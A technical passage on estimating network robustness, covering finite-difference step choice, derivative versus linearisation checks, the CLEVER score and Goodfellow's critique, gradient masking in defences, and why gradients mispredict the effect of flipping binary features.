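*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proposed this method for the Jacobian of a whole network and noted that software with only reverse mode can still compute $Jv$. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) likewise alternates forward and backward passes without building the Jacobian. Many papers instead apply power iteration to each layer's weight matrix. In a plain ReLU network, the product of the layers' norms bounds the slope at every input, though usually very loosely, while the norm of the Jacobian describes the slope at only one input.

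### Choosing the step of a finite difference

For a step of length $h$ in direction $v$, the forward and central differences are

$$\frac{f(x+hv) - f(x)}{h} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{f(x+hv) - f(x-hv)}{2h}.$$

For $x^3$ at $x = 1$, where the derivative is 3, the forward difference is $3 + 3h + h^2$ and the central difference is $3 + h^2$. With $h = 0.1$ they give 3.31 and 3.01. The gap from 3 is the truncation error, which comes from using a finite step. By Taylor's theorem, it is about $\tfrac{h}{2}|f''|$ for the forward difference and $\tfrac{h^2}{6}|f'''|$ for the central difference, where the $f''$ terms from the two sides cancel.

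A smaller step reduces the truncation error but increases the rounding error. A computer stores a number with a relative error of up to $u$, which is $2^{-24} \approx 6\times10^{-8}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $2^{-53} \approx 1.1\times10^{-16}$ in 64-bit. If two outputs are close to 1, their difference can be off by $2u$, and dividing by a small $h$ magnifies this error. With $h = 10^{-8}$, for example, $1 + h$ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the forward difference at $x = 1$ is zero for every function.

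Suppose the function and its derivatives are all of order one. The total errors are then about

$$E_{\text{forward}} = \frac{h}{2} + \frac{2u}{h}, \qquad E_{\text{central}} = \frac{h^2}{6} + \frac{u}{h}.$$

Setting the derivative of each error with respect to $h$ to zero gives the best steps, $h = 2\sqrt{u}$ and $h = \sqrt[3]{3u}$. A common rule of thumb drops the factor of 3 and uses $\sqrt[3]{u}$, which raises the error by only 12%. With that rule for the central difference, the numbers are:

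| Arithmetic | Forward step | Forward error | Central step | Central error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 64-bit | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) also puts the smallest error of central differences in 64-bit arithmetic near $10^{-11}$. *Comparison of Derivative Estimation Methods in Solving Optimal Control Problems* (2019) found that this error fell as the step shrank to about $10^{-5}$, then rose again at smaller steps.

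In real networks, the function and its derivatives are not all of order one. Mikulski and Uhl point out that the best step for a central difference depends on the ratio between the function and its third derivative, which changes as the network trains. They therefore try a range of steps, for example 50 between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-1}$, and keep the one whose result is closest to automatic differentiation. This is a sensible way to choose a step, but it can't test automatic differentiation because it assumes that automatic differentiation is correct.

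To test a computed derivative, we can plot its disagreement with a central difference against the step size $h$. If the derivative is right, the disagreement shrinks in proportion to $h^2$ until rounding error dominates. If it is wrong, the disagreement levels off at the size of the mistake. For example, the derivative of $x^3$ at 1 is 3, so a program that returned 2.9 would disagree with the central difference by about 0.1 at every small step.

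Low precision can make the test useless. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with $u = 2^{-8} \approx 0.004$. For this $u$, the formulas above give a best forward step of 0.125 and an error of 0.125 in a derivative of magnitude about 1. It is better to run the network in 32 or 64 bits for the check.

Second derivatives, which we need for curvature, are harder still to estimate, because the formula $[f(x+hv) - 2f(x) + f(x-hv)]/h^2$ divides the rounding error by $h^2$ instead of $h$. By Mikulski and Uhl's scaling rule, the best step $h$ is on the order of 0.02 in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-4}$ in 64-bit.

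One way to avoid the rounding problem is to take an imaginary step. For $x^3$ at 1, the imaginary part of $(1+ih)^3$ divided by $h$ is $3 - h^2$, which is close to the exact derivative, 3, when $h$ is small. This method doesn't subtract nearly equal numbers, so $h$ can be tiny, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that the rounding error is smaller. But every operation in the network has to accept complex numbers, and an ordinary ReLU accepts only real ones.

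### Power iteration with finite differences

Evans and Tanner (2026) combine the two methods in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. They study how much a network's weights, rather than its input, must change to alter its prediction, which matters for network compression. They need the largest singular value of the Jacobian with respect to the weights, which may number in the millions.

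Their algorithm is power iteration with $Jv$ replaced by a central difference. It picks a random direction $v$ in weight space, runs the network on the same input with the weights moved by $+\epsilon v$ and by $-\epsilon v$, and divides the difference in scores by $2\epsilon$. Backpropagation then multiplies the result by $J^\top$. About ten rounds with $\epsilon$ near $10^{-3}$ were enough for stable results, and different random starts changed the estimate by less than 0.2%. The same algorithm works for the input Jacobian used here if we move the input instead of the weights.

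The step has to be small enough to keep the activation pattern fixed. If it does, and only one layer's weights change, the scores are linear in those weights and the central difference is exact apart from rounding. The ReLU example from the previous section shows what happens otherwise. Its margin was

$$m(x) = 6 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2),$$

with a slope of −4 at $x = 0$. A central difference with $h = 0.1$ gives −4 exactly. With $h = 0.5$ it gives −6.4, because the second unit has switched on at one end of the step. That is neither the slope at 0 nor the slope of −12 beyond 0.2.

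Evans and Tanner applied the algorithm to one input of ResNet18, an image classifier. The margin was 2.55 and the estimated singular value about 564, so the smallest weight change that could alter the prediction was about $2.55/(\sqrt{2} \times 564) \approx 0.003$. They then pruned the network by setting its smallest weights to zero. The prediction stayed the same after a weight change of 0.073 but changed at 0.091, both more than twenty times the estimate. A large gap is expected because pruning doesn't move the weights in the worst direction.

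They call the result a provable threshold under their assumptions. They assume, among other things, that the singular value at the original weights describes the slope all the way to the new weights, so 0.003 is an estimate, not a certificate. Evans and Tanner use a related linear approximation for Phi-2, a small language model, and describe it more cautiously as "a sensitivity analysis tool rather than a formal certificate".

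### The derivative check and the linearisation check

Checking a gradient with finite differences can mean two things. A derivative check compares the finite difference over a tiny step with the result of automatic differentiation. If they disagree, and neither a kink nor rounding is the cause, there is a bug. A linearisation check takes a step as long as the perturbation budget and compares the network's output there with the output that the local linearisation predicts. A disagreement means that the linear estimate is inaccurate at that distance, even if the derivative is correct.

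The ReLU margin above passes a derivative check at $x = 0$ with $h = 0.001$, since both methods give −4. With a budget of 0.5, the linearisation predicts a margin of $2 - 4 \times 0.5 = 0$, but the true margin is −2.4.

The derivative check and the linearisation check are easy to confuse because they use the same arithmetic. The truncation error of a forward difference, multiplied by $h$, is exactly the linearisation error. In a derivative check we choose $h$ to make this error small, but a linearisation check is meant to measure it, so reducing $h$ until the numbers agree would make the check useless.

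A central difference is also unsuitable for checking a linearisation. For example, suppose the margin at distance $t$ along some line is $2 - 4t - 4t^2$. The central difference at $t = 0$ is −4 for every step length, because the quadratic term cancels. But at $t = 0.5$ the linear prediction is 0 and the true margin is −1.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Router*, carried out a linearisation check on three multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They linearised each model's image features at one input, moved away from it in the direction of an ordinary image, and divided the length of the linearisation error by the length of the true feature vector. The relative errors were:

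| Step length | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Li and colleagues conclude that all three models are clearly linear for small enough steps. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL don't really support this over the range they measured. Close to a point where a function is differentiable, the linearisation error must shrink faster than the step. But when the step shrank tenfold, from 1 to 0.1, Qwen2.5-VL's error only fell from 0.49 to 0.21. The linear approximation may only be accurate for steps much smaller than 0.1, or rounding may contribute to the error.

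The low relative errors for InternVL3 can also mislead, because the denominator is the length of the whole feature vector, not the length of the change in it. If the vector has length 100 and a step changes it by 3, predicting no change gives a relative error of only 0.03. For judging a first-order radius, it would be more useful to compare the linearisation error of a margin with the margin itself.

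### Random directions and the worst case

The derivative check and the linearisation check both need a direction to move in, and a random one is easy to choose. A random direction is good for checking the derivative, but it hides the error in the linear approximation that the linearisation check is meant to find.

Let the gradient of the margin have L2 norm $G$ in $d$ dimensions, and rotate the axes so that it points along the first one. A random step $v$ of length 1 then sees the slope $Gv_1$. The squares of the $d$ entries of $v$ add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, $1/d$. The typical (root-mean-square) slope is therefore

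$$\frac{G}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions and $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, so the slope along a random direction is typically about 1/55 of the gradient norm. With a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 5, the first-order radius is 0.4, but dividing the margin by the typical random slope would give 22. Trying more directions hardly helps, because even the steepest of a million random directions typically has a slope of only about 9% of the gradient norm.

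Curvature is even harder to detect with random steps if the margin curves along only one direction. In $d$ dimensions, the linearisation error for a random step of length $r$ is then on average $1/d$ of the error for a step of the same length along that direction. In the example $2 - 4t - 4t^2$, the error at distance 0.5 is 1. If all the curvature lies along that line in a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random step of length 0.5 has an average error of about 0.0003.

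A linearisation check should therefore use the directions an attacker would. The first to try is the one that lowers the linearised margin fastest, which for an L2 budget is the negative gradient of the margin. One can then search within the budget for the step with the largest linearisation error. Some training methods use this largest error as a penalty.

However, the gradient direction is a poor choice for a derivative check. If a bug makes the software return $(3, 0)$ for the linear classifier with gradient $(3, 4)$, both methods give a slope of 3 along the returned gradient, and the check passes. The computed L2 radius would then be 0.67 instead of 0.4. A random direction would almost always expose the bug, because it also changes the second feature.

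### What a passed check establishes

Passing a derivative check is evidence that the program differentiates the network correctly at one input, along the tested directions and up to rounding error. The check does not measure how far from that input the derivative remains useful. For example, a network that rounds its inputs usually passes because the computed derivative and the finite difference are both zero, but a zero derivative makes the first-order radius infinite.

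A passed linearisation check shows that the linear prediction was accurate at the tested points. It doesn't cover other directions or the intermediate points of a step, where the margin can fall below zero and then recover. In a continuous space, no finite number of tests can rule out failures at untested points without a bound on the slope or curvature between the tested ones. Tight bounds take a lot of computation. Luo and colleagues note that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, and that even approximating it is hard under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

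A failed linearisation check can be more conclusive than a passed one. If the prediction changes at a valid input within the budget, that input is a successful attack, and any claimed radius larger than the step is wrong.

A derivative check for a flag compares the network's output at 1 with its output at a value such as 0.999, which no app can have. A linearisation check uses a step of exactly 1, so both inputs are valid.

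## When do these estimates mislead even for images?

Images can change in small enough steps for derivatives to be meaningful, but the gradient at an image can still poorly indicate how far the image must move before the prediction changes. The gradient can be informative at the image but change on the way to the decision boundary. It can also be small or uninformative from the start even though a small change to the image would alter the prediction, a problem called gradient masking. Both problems affect CLEVER, which estimates a robustness bound from sampled gradients.

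### How CLEVER estimates the steepest gradient

The local Lipschitz certificate needs the steepest gradient of the margin in a ball around the image. For one competing class, Weng and colleagues estimate this gradient and the resulting radius as follows:

1. Pick 1,024 random points in a ball of radius 5 around the image and compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each.
2. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 norms.
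3. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them. This is a bell-like curve with an upper end-point that it never exceeds.
5. Take the end-point as the steepest gradient, divide the margin by it, and cap the result at 5.

For example, suppose the margin is 2, the largest maximum is 9.6, and the fitted curve ends at 10. The score is then 0.2, slightly more conservative than the 0.208 we would get from the largest gradient in the sample.

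The reason for the reverse Weibull curve is a theorem about extremes. If the maximum of a growing sample settles into any distribution at all after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families, and Weng and colleagues chose the one that suits a quantity with a finite upper limit. They also tested the fit. Depending on the network, a standard statistical test found no conflict between the curve and the maxima in 93% to 100% of cases. That is good evidence about the sampled maxima, but not about regions that the sample missed. (For ReLU networks, the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, so the maxima of large samples all pile up at the largest one.)

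Missed regions are a serious worry because almost all random points in a high-dimensional ball fall near its surface. In a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions, the share of the volume within distance $r$ of the centre is $(r/R)^d$. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per image. With $R = 5$, about 95% of random points lie more than 4.995 away from the image, and the chance that a point lies within 4.9 is about $10^{-27}$. But attacks on one of the CIFAR networks that Weng and colleagues tested succeeded at average distances between 0.19 and 0.84. CLEVER therefore practically never samples a gradient between the image and its nearest adversarial example. Its score is only safe if the gradients at distance 5 are at least as steep as those close to the image.

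### How often is the score too high?

An image's score is not a lower bound if an attack on that image succeeds at a smaller distance. Weng and colleagues compared scores with attack distances on eleven networks, mainly using Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that makes the network predict a chosen class.

They counted the failures for three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, at most 4% of the L2 scores exceeded the attack distance. For Inception-v3 it was between 15% and 25%, depending on the target class. These are minimum failure rates, since a better attack might expose more. For some smaller networks even the average score was too high:

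| Network | Target class | Average score (L2) | Average attack distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | runner-up | 0.234 | 0.287 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR | runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |
| Bounded ReLUs, MNIST | runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| Bounded ReLUs, MNIST | least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |

Weng and colleagues point out that when the score failed for Inception-v3, it was only slightly too high. But for the CIFAR network in the table, the average score is more than twice the attack distance. Under L-infinity, none of the ImageNet scores exceeded the attack distance, but the average scores were about 3 to 11 times smaller than the distances found by an iterated gradient attack.

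They also interpret a small gap between the score and the attack as a sign that the attack is nearly the best possible. This would follow if the score were a true lower bound, but their own counts show that it sometimes isn't.

The score is also slow to compute. On a 2018-era graphics card, one batch of 1,024 gradients took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, so 500 batches take over an hour for each image and target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave much the same result.

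### Goodfellow's staircase

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that the CLEVER score can be wrong by any factor. Its counterexample is an ordinary, vulnerable network with a step added to round the input first.

In a one-dimensional example, the margin $2 - 4x$ is 2 at $x = 0$ and reaches zero at $x = 0.5$. If we first round $x$ up to the next multiple of 0.1, the margin falls in jumps of 0.4 and reaches zero just past $x = 0.4$. The network is about as fragile as before, but every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER returns its maximum score of 5.

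One could object that CLEVER is only meant for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a function with jumps has none. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp. Suppose the ramps take up one part in 100 million of the line. The steepest slope is now finite, at 400 million, but 512,000 random points have only about a 0.5% chance of hitting a ramp. The results for this margin are:

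- CLEVER score: 5
- true distance: about 0.4
- certificate from the true Lipschitz constant: 0.000000005

The certificate is correct but useless, so in this case even perfect knowledge of the steepest gradient wouldn't help much.

Goodfellow also argues that the problem can arise by accident. Computers round numbers, so strictly speaking no function they compute is both Lipschitz continuous and non-constant. More practically, a sigmoid unit (which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1) can saturate so far that its gradient rounds to zero. Someone who gets a high CLEVER score can't tell from the score whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished.

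Bounded ReLUs may be one cause of misleading estimates. Their output is capped, and a unit at its cap passes no gradient back. The MNIST network whose average scores were too high for every type of target class uses them. However, a CIFAR network with the same kind of unit had scores well below the attack distances, so the cap can't be the whole explanation.

### What the reply settles

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that one can get around the rounding by treating it, during the backward pass, as if it returned its input unchanged, and computing the network's gradient at the rounded image. This method, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), comes from work on attacks.

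A test of the method on 100 ImageNet images and a 121-layer network used two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. Average scores against the runner-up class were 0.142 with no preprocessing, 0.102 when each colour value was cut from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the preprocessing no longer made the network falsely appear highly robust.

This settles the case in which the evaluator knows which layer masks the gradient and has a smooth substitute for it. Goodfellow had already accepted that case, writing that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates if its user knows about the problem and removes it. But using the substitute doesn't make the score a lower bound for the network with rounding, because BPDA ignores the jumps that rounding causes. Cutting a colour value to 3 bits turns brightness 31 into 0 and leaves 32 unchanged, so a change of one brightness level can move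 the network's real input by 32 levels. On a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.102 is enough to shift 676 colour values by one level each. If all of them are next to a threshold, the network's input moves by about 3.3.

An attacker can use any approximate gradient, because running the real network on the resulting image shows whether the attack worked. A lower bound computed from an approximate gradient can't be checked this way.

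The rest of the reply is weaker. Weng and colleagues say that saturation doesn't affect CLEVER because they differentiate the scores before the softmax. That avoids saturation in the softmax but not in sigmoid units deeper in the network. They also say that numerical trouble mostly affects finite differences, whereas CLEVER uses backpropagation. They are right about rounding in the outputs, but backpropagation can still return zero when a unit saturates. For networks that have learned to mask their gradients around the training images, they say only that random sampling is likely to escape the masked region. It probably does, since nearly all samples land far from the image, but this also means that sampling can miss a steep drop right next to the image.

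They also introduced a second-order score that uses the gradient at the image and a bound on curvature. To estimate the bound, they sampled points, used power iteration to find the norm of the second-derivative matrix at each, and fitted a reverse Weibull curve as before. On a CIFAR network with smooth activations, the two versions gave similar averages, between 0.024 and 0.057, or about a quarter to a seventh of the attack distances. The second-order score was higher for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random. The second-order score does not protect against masking. On Goodfellow's staircase, the sampled second derivatives are also zero, so the score would again be 5.

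In their July 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues still list extreme-value theory as one way to estimate a Lipschitz constant, and cover certified robustness as a separate subject. To check the constants of common activation functions, they search for the steepest gradient with an optimiser instead of sampling at random. For the sigmoid, for example, they found 1/4, where earlier work had used 1. A search can find steep places that random points miss, but it still returns only the steepest gradient found so far. It also needs useful second derivatives, which a ReLU network or a staircase function doesn't have.

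### Exact measurements on the way to an adversarial image

For a ReLU network, we can compute the output exactly along a straight line between two inputs, without sampling. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, first find every point on the line where a unit in the first layer switches on or off. Between these points, the inputs to the second layer change linearly, so they can find that layer's switching points in the same way, and so on through the network. The whole network is linear on each final piece. The number of pieces could in theory grow exponentially with the number of layers, but the method often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

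The one-input ReLU margin used earlier has two linear pieces between 0 and 0.5. Real networks have far more. In three CIFAR-10 networks, the line from an all-black image to a test photograph crossed an average of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces.

Exact measurement can reveal behaviour that sampling misses. In a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, Sotoudeh and Thakur found a stretch where the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one and back again, which a plot based on sampled points didn't show.

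They then measured the line from an image to an adversarial version made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, depending on the sign of its gradient. For comparison, they also moved each image by the same amount in a random direction. In ordinary networks, the adversarial line had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as the random one. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for roughly a quarter of the images there was no excess.

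The number of pieces doesn't measure how much the slope changes between them, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient on each piece with the gradient at the original image, giving longer pieces more weight. The average difference was more than 250%. They conclude that the linear approximation is not particularly good over this distance, and that their results contradict a well-known explanation by Goodfellow and two co-authors, that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear.

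The measurements rule out the strict version of that explanation, in which an image and its adversarial version share one linear piece. They may not rule out a looser version. A gradient has thousands of components, and most of its change could be at right angles to the line between the two images, where it wouldn't affect the margin's slope along that line. And the one-step attack changed the predictions, so the gradient at the image pointed in a useful direction even if it was a poor guide to distance.

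Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in the input, so linear estimates are likely to be more accurate for them, unless the training has only masked their gradients.

### Why a gradient penalty at the training points isn't enough

One way to increase the first-order radius is to train the network to have a smaller gradient. Jakubovitz and Giryes do this by adding the size of the Jacobian at each training image to the training loss. This penalty applies only at the training images, so the gradient can still be steep elsewhere.

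Suppose two training points of different classes lie at distance 1 from each other. The margin for the first point's class is 2 at that point ($t = 0$) and −2 at the other ($t = 1$). These two functions both fit:

| Margin between the points | Slope at either point | Steepest slope between them | First-order radius at $t = 0$ | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 - 4t$ | −4 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
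| $2 - 12t^2 + 8t^3$ | 0 | −6 | infinite | 0.5 |

The margin has to fall by 4 over a distance of 1, so its average slope is −4 regardless of training. A penalty on the slope at the two points favours the curved function, which is flat there and steeper in between. This changes the first-order radius from correct to infinite without moving the decision boundary.

The penalty can also make a real network more robust by removing gradient components that the network doesn't need to tell the classes apart. These components may make up much of the gradient. But a lower penalty can reflect either this improvement or the cosmetic one in the table.

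### Penalising the linearisation error

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, add the missing part to the penalty. They work with the loss $\ell$, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Their local linearity measure is the largest linearisation error of the loss within the budget $\epsilon$:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \nabla\ell(x)^\top\delta\right|.$$

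Any change in the loss consists of the change that the gradient predicts plus the linearisation error, so for every $\delta$ within the budget

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\nabla\ell(x)^\top\delta| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

A gradient penalty shrinks the first term on the right but does not limit $\gamma$. Qin and colleagues penalise both. The same inequality holds for a margin, as the two functions in the table show for a step of 0.5 towards the other training point. The straight margin has a gradient term of 2 and no linearisation error, while the curved one has no gradient term and a linearisation error of 2. The total is 2 in both cases, exactly enough to reduce the margin to zero, so the flatter slope at the training point gives no advantage.

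If we knew $\gamma$ exactly for the margin, the inequality would give a certificate. In practice, Qin and colleagues search for the worst $\delta$ with a few steps of gradient ascent. This search can miss a larger error, so the resulting estimate of $\gamma$ is good enough for training but not for a certificate.

For the usual cross-entropy loss, they show that $\gamma$ alone nearly suffices. If the correct class has probability $p$, the gradient term is at most $\sqrt{2\gamma/p}$, apart from an approximation error in the proof. With $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this bound is 0.47. It holds because cross-entropy curves wherever it slopes. A margin can be perfectly linear and very steep, so the bound does not extend to margins. On ImageNet, penalising both $\gamma$ and the gradient term worked better than penalising $\gamma$ alone.

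The standard alternative is adversarial training, which attacks each training image and trains the network on the result. Using only one or two attack steps saves compute, but the network can then learn to defeat the weak attack by curving its loss surface so that following the gradient at the image produces a harmless perturbation. Qin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. Their strongest attack targets every class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works.

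| Training | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 1 step | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2 steps | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 4 steps | 45.91% |
| Adversarial training, 16 steps | 46.14% |
| Linearity penalty only, 2 steps | 44.50% |

After adversarial training with one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 on the training images. With four or more, it was around 0.1. The linearity penalty discourages bending the loss surface, because bending increases $\gamma$. Its main advantage is that it works even when the search takes very few steps, since adversarial training does about as well once it uses four.

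On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the two-step penalty gave 47.0% accuracy under attack after 7 hours of training, while 30-step adversarial training gave 39.7% after 36 hours on the same hardware. With a budget of 16/255, accuracy under attack was below 7% for both methods.

The best CIFAR-10 result in the paper was 52.81%. Later networks did better. The networks that Gomes (2022) tested in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* included an adversarially trained one from 2020 that kept 61.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

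### Can linearisation error reveal masking?

Gomes wanted to measure how strongly a network masks its gradients without designing a new attack for each one. One of his measures is the linearisation error of the predicted class's score, divided by the true score at the changed image and averaged over images. These are some of his results on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 8/255 except where a row gives a different budget for training:

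| Training | Gradient norm of the loss | Relative linearisation error | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.068 | 3.9 | 43% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 1 step, trained at 16/255 | 0.742 | 11.3 | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 7 steps | 0.020 | 0.43 | 35% | 27.5% |
| Jacobian penalty, strongest setting | 0.025 | 0.49 | 18.5% | 10% |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 0.021 | 2.0 | 71.5% | 39% |

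The network in the second row classified only 71% of unaltered images correctly, so the one-step attack raised its accuracy. Its gradient is also the largest in the table, so masking can result from a large gradient that points the wrong way as well as from a small one.

The gradient norm predicts robustness poorly here. It is nearly the same for the seven-step network, the Jacobian penalty and Feature Scatter, but their accuracies under AutoAttack are 27.5%, 10% and 39% respectively. The Jacobian penalty produced some real robustness and no obvious masking. Its linearisation error was close to the seven-step network's at 8/255 but about four times that network's at 16/255 (2.4 against 0.57), which is consistent with the penalty controlling the network only near the image.

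Among defended networks, the linearisation error distinguishes those that mask their gradients from those that don't. It was between 2.0 and 11.3 for the six that Gomes had identified as masking their gradients, and between 0.09 and 1.1 for the rest. But it was also between 3.9 and 5.4 for undefended networks, which had not been trained to mask their gradients. A high error therefore shows that the linear estimate is unreliable, but we need to compare weak and strong attacks to show that the network looks more robust than it is.

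Some of the agreement also follows from how Gomes identified masking. He relied largely on the gap between one-step and stronger attacks, and a one-step attack fails precisely when the linear prediction is bad. Dividing by the true score also makes the ratio very large when that score is near zero. At a perturbation size of 16/255, one network had an average ratio of 148.5. Gomes prefers two other measures. One compares the direction of a one-step attack with that of a longer attack, and the other compares successive steps of the longer attack. He warns that the normal range of all these measures depends on the network's architecture, so one needs a robust network of the same type for comparison.

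### A masked defence from 2024

Gradient masking has continued to mislead evaluations. In 2024, a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere combined noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of one network. It appeared robust under AutoAttack. Its gradients also looked meaningful to people, as they do in many truly robust networks. For example, using them to make an image more like a cat added cat-like features.

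In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the defence severely masks gradients, for two reasons. It adds fresh random noise on every run, so the gradient changes each time. It also combines its layers' predictions using CrossMax, which rescales them and then keeps only the third-highest score for each class. When they plotted the loss around an image, it was full of spikes, but it became much smoother when they held the random choices fixed.

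They also checked whether the original evaluation could find adversarial examples when they exist. They retrained the last layer so that every image had an adversarial example within the budget, then ran the original attack on the altered network. The attack found one for only 60% of the images.

Their own attack used known techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed the attack on that smoother network, and applied the resulting images to the real defence. They also averaged gradients over many random runs. On 100 test images with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell as follows:

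| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Plain gradient attack, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Best combination | 10.9% | 13.6% |

A first-order radius for this defence would apply only to a single random run. Checking the derivative with the noise held fixed wouldn't reveal this problem, because the gradient for that run is correct.

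The first version of the re-evaluation also contained an error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's result, so the final changes were up to ten times too large. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images from one of their attacks and used a separate program to test them against the original images and the real defence.

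## Why does a small-step derivative say little about a whole flip?

Flipping a binary feature moves it all the way from 0 to 1, but the derivative describes only the start of that move. A gradient-based estimate of the flip's effect can therefore be far off, even if the network is smooth and ordinary and its gradient is accurate. This problem is more basic than gradient masking, which affects only some image classifiers.

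### One flag, two opposite errors

Suppose a malware detector has a single flag $t$ and computes the score

$$s(t) = \text{sigmoid}(10t - 5) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10t-5)}}.$$

The score is 0.007 without the flag and 0.993 with it, and the detector reports malware above 0.5. The slope at $t = 0$ is 0.066. A central difference with a step of 0.001 gives the same value, so the derivative is correct. But flipping the flag changes the score by 0.987, about 15 times the change predicted by the slope. At $t = 0$ the score is 0.493 below the threshold, which gives a first-order radius of $0.493/0.066 \approx 7.4$ flips, even though flipping the detector's only flag changes the prediction.

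The slope is so small because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. It is steepest at $t = 0.5$, where the slope is 2.5, but an app either has the flag or doesn't, so $t$ is always 0 or 1 for a real app.

Now take the score $1 - e^{-20t}$. Its slope at 0 is 20, and the flip changes it by almost exactly 1, so this time the prediction is 20 times too large. If the app already has the flag and the attacker removes it, the prediction comes from the slope at 1 instead:

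| Score | Flip | Change predicted from the slope | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(10t − 5) | 0 to 1 | +0.066 | +0.987 |
| sigmoid(10t − 5) | 1 to 0 | −0.066 | −0.987 |
| 1 − exp(−20t) | 0 to 1 | +20 | +1 |
| 1 − exp(−20t) | 1 to 0 | −0.00000004 | −1 |

The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the effect of a flip. For the second score, it is far too large in one direction and far too small in the other.

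We can avoid the problem in the first example by differentiating before the sigmoid, as Jakubovitz and Giryes do with the softmax. The value there, $10t - 5$, is linear, so its slope of 10 gives the exact change over the whole flip. This only works because the sigmoid is the last step. If a hidden unit computes the same curve and later layers process its output, we can't remove the sigmoid.

*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem for graph neural networks, which classify nodes, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. The features and links are often 0 or 1. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that choosing a flip by its gradient has unpredictable results unless the model is linear between 0 and 1. Their example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$, whose computed gradient at 0 is 0 although the flip raises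 the output by 1. But the function has a kink at 0, and the gradient is 0 there only because software assigns that value. The slope just to the right is 1, which would predict the change correctly. $\mathrm{ReLU}(2t-1)$ is a better example because it has the same outputs at 0 and 1, and its slope at 0 is 0 without any such convention.

### Averaging the slope over the flip

The effect of a flip equals the average slope between 0 and 1:

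$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt.$$

Wu and colleagues therefore replace the gradient with integrated gradients, which average the slope over several intermediate points. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) do something similar for links in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* They point out that earlier attacks wrongly treated the slope as constant while a link goes from 0 to 1.

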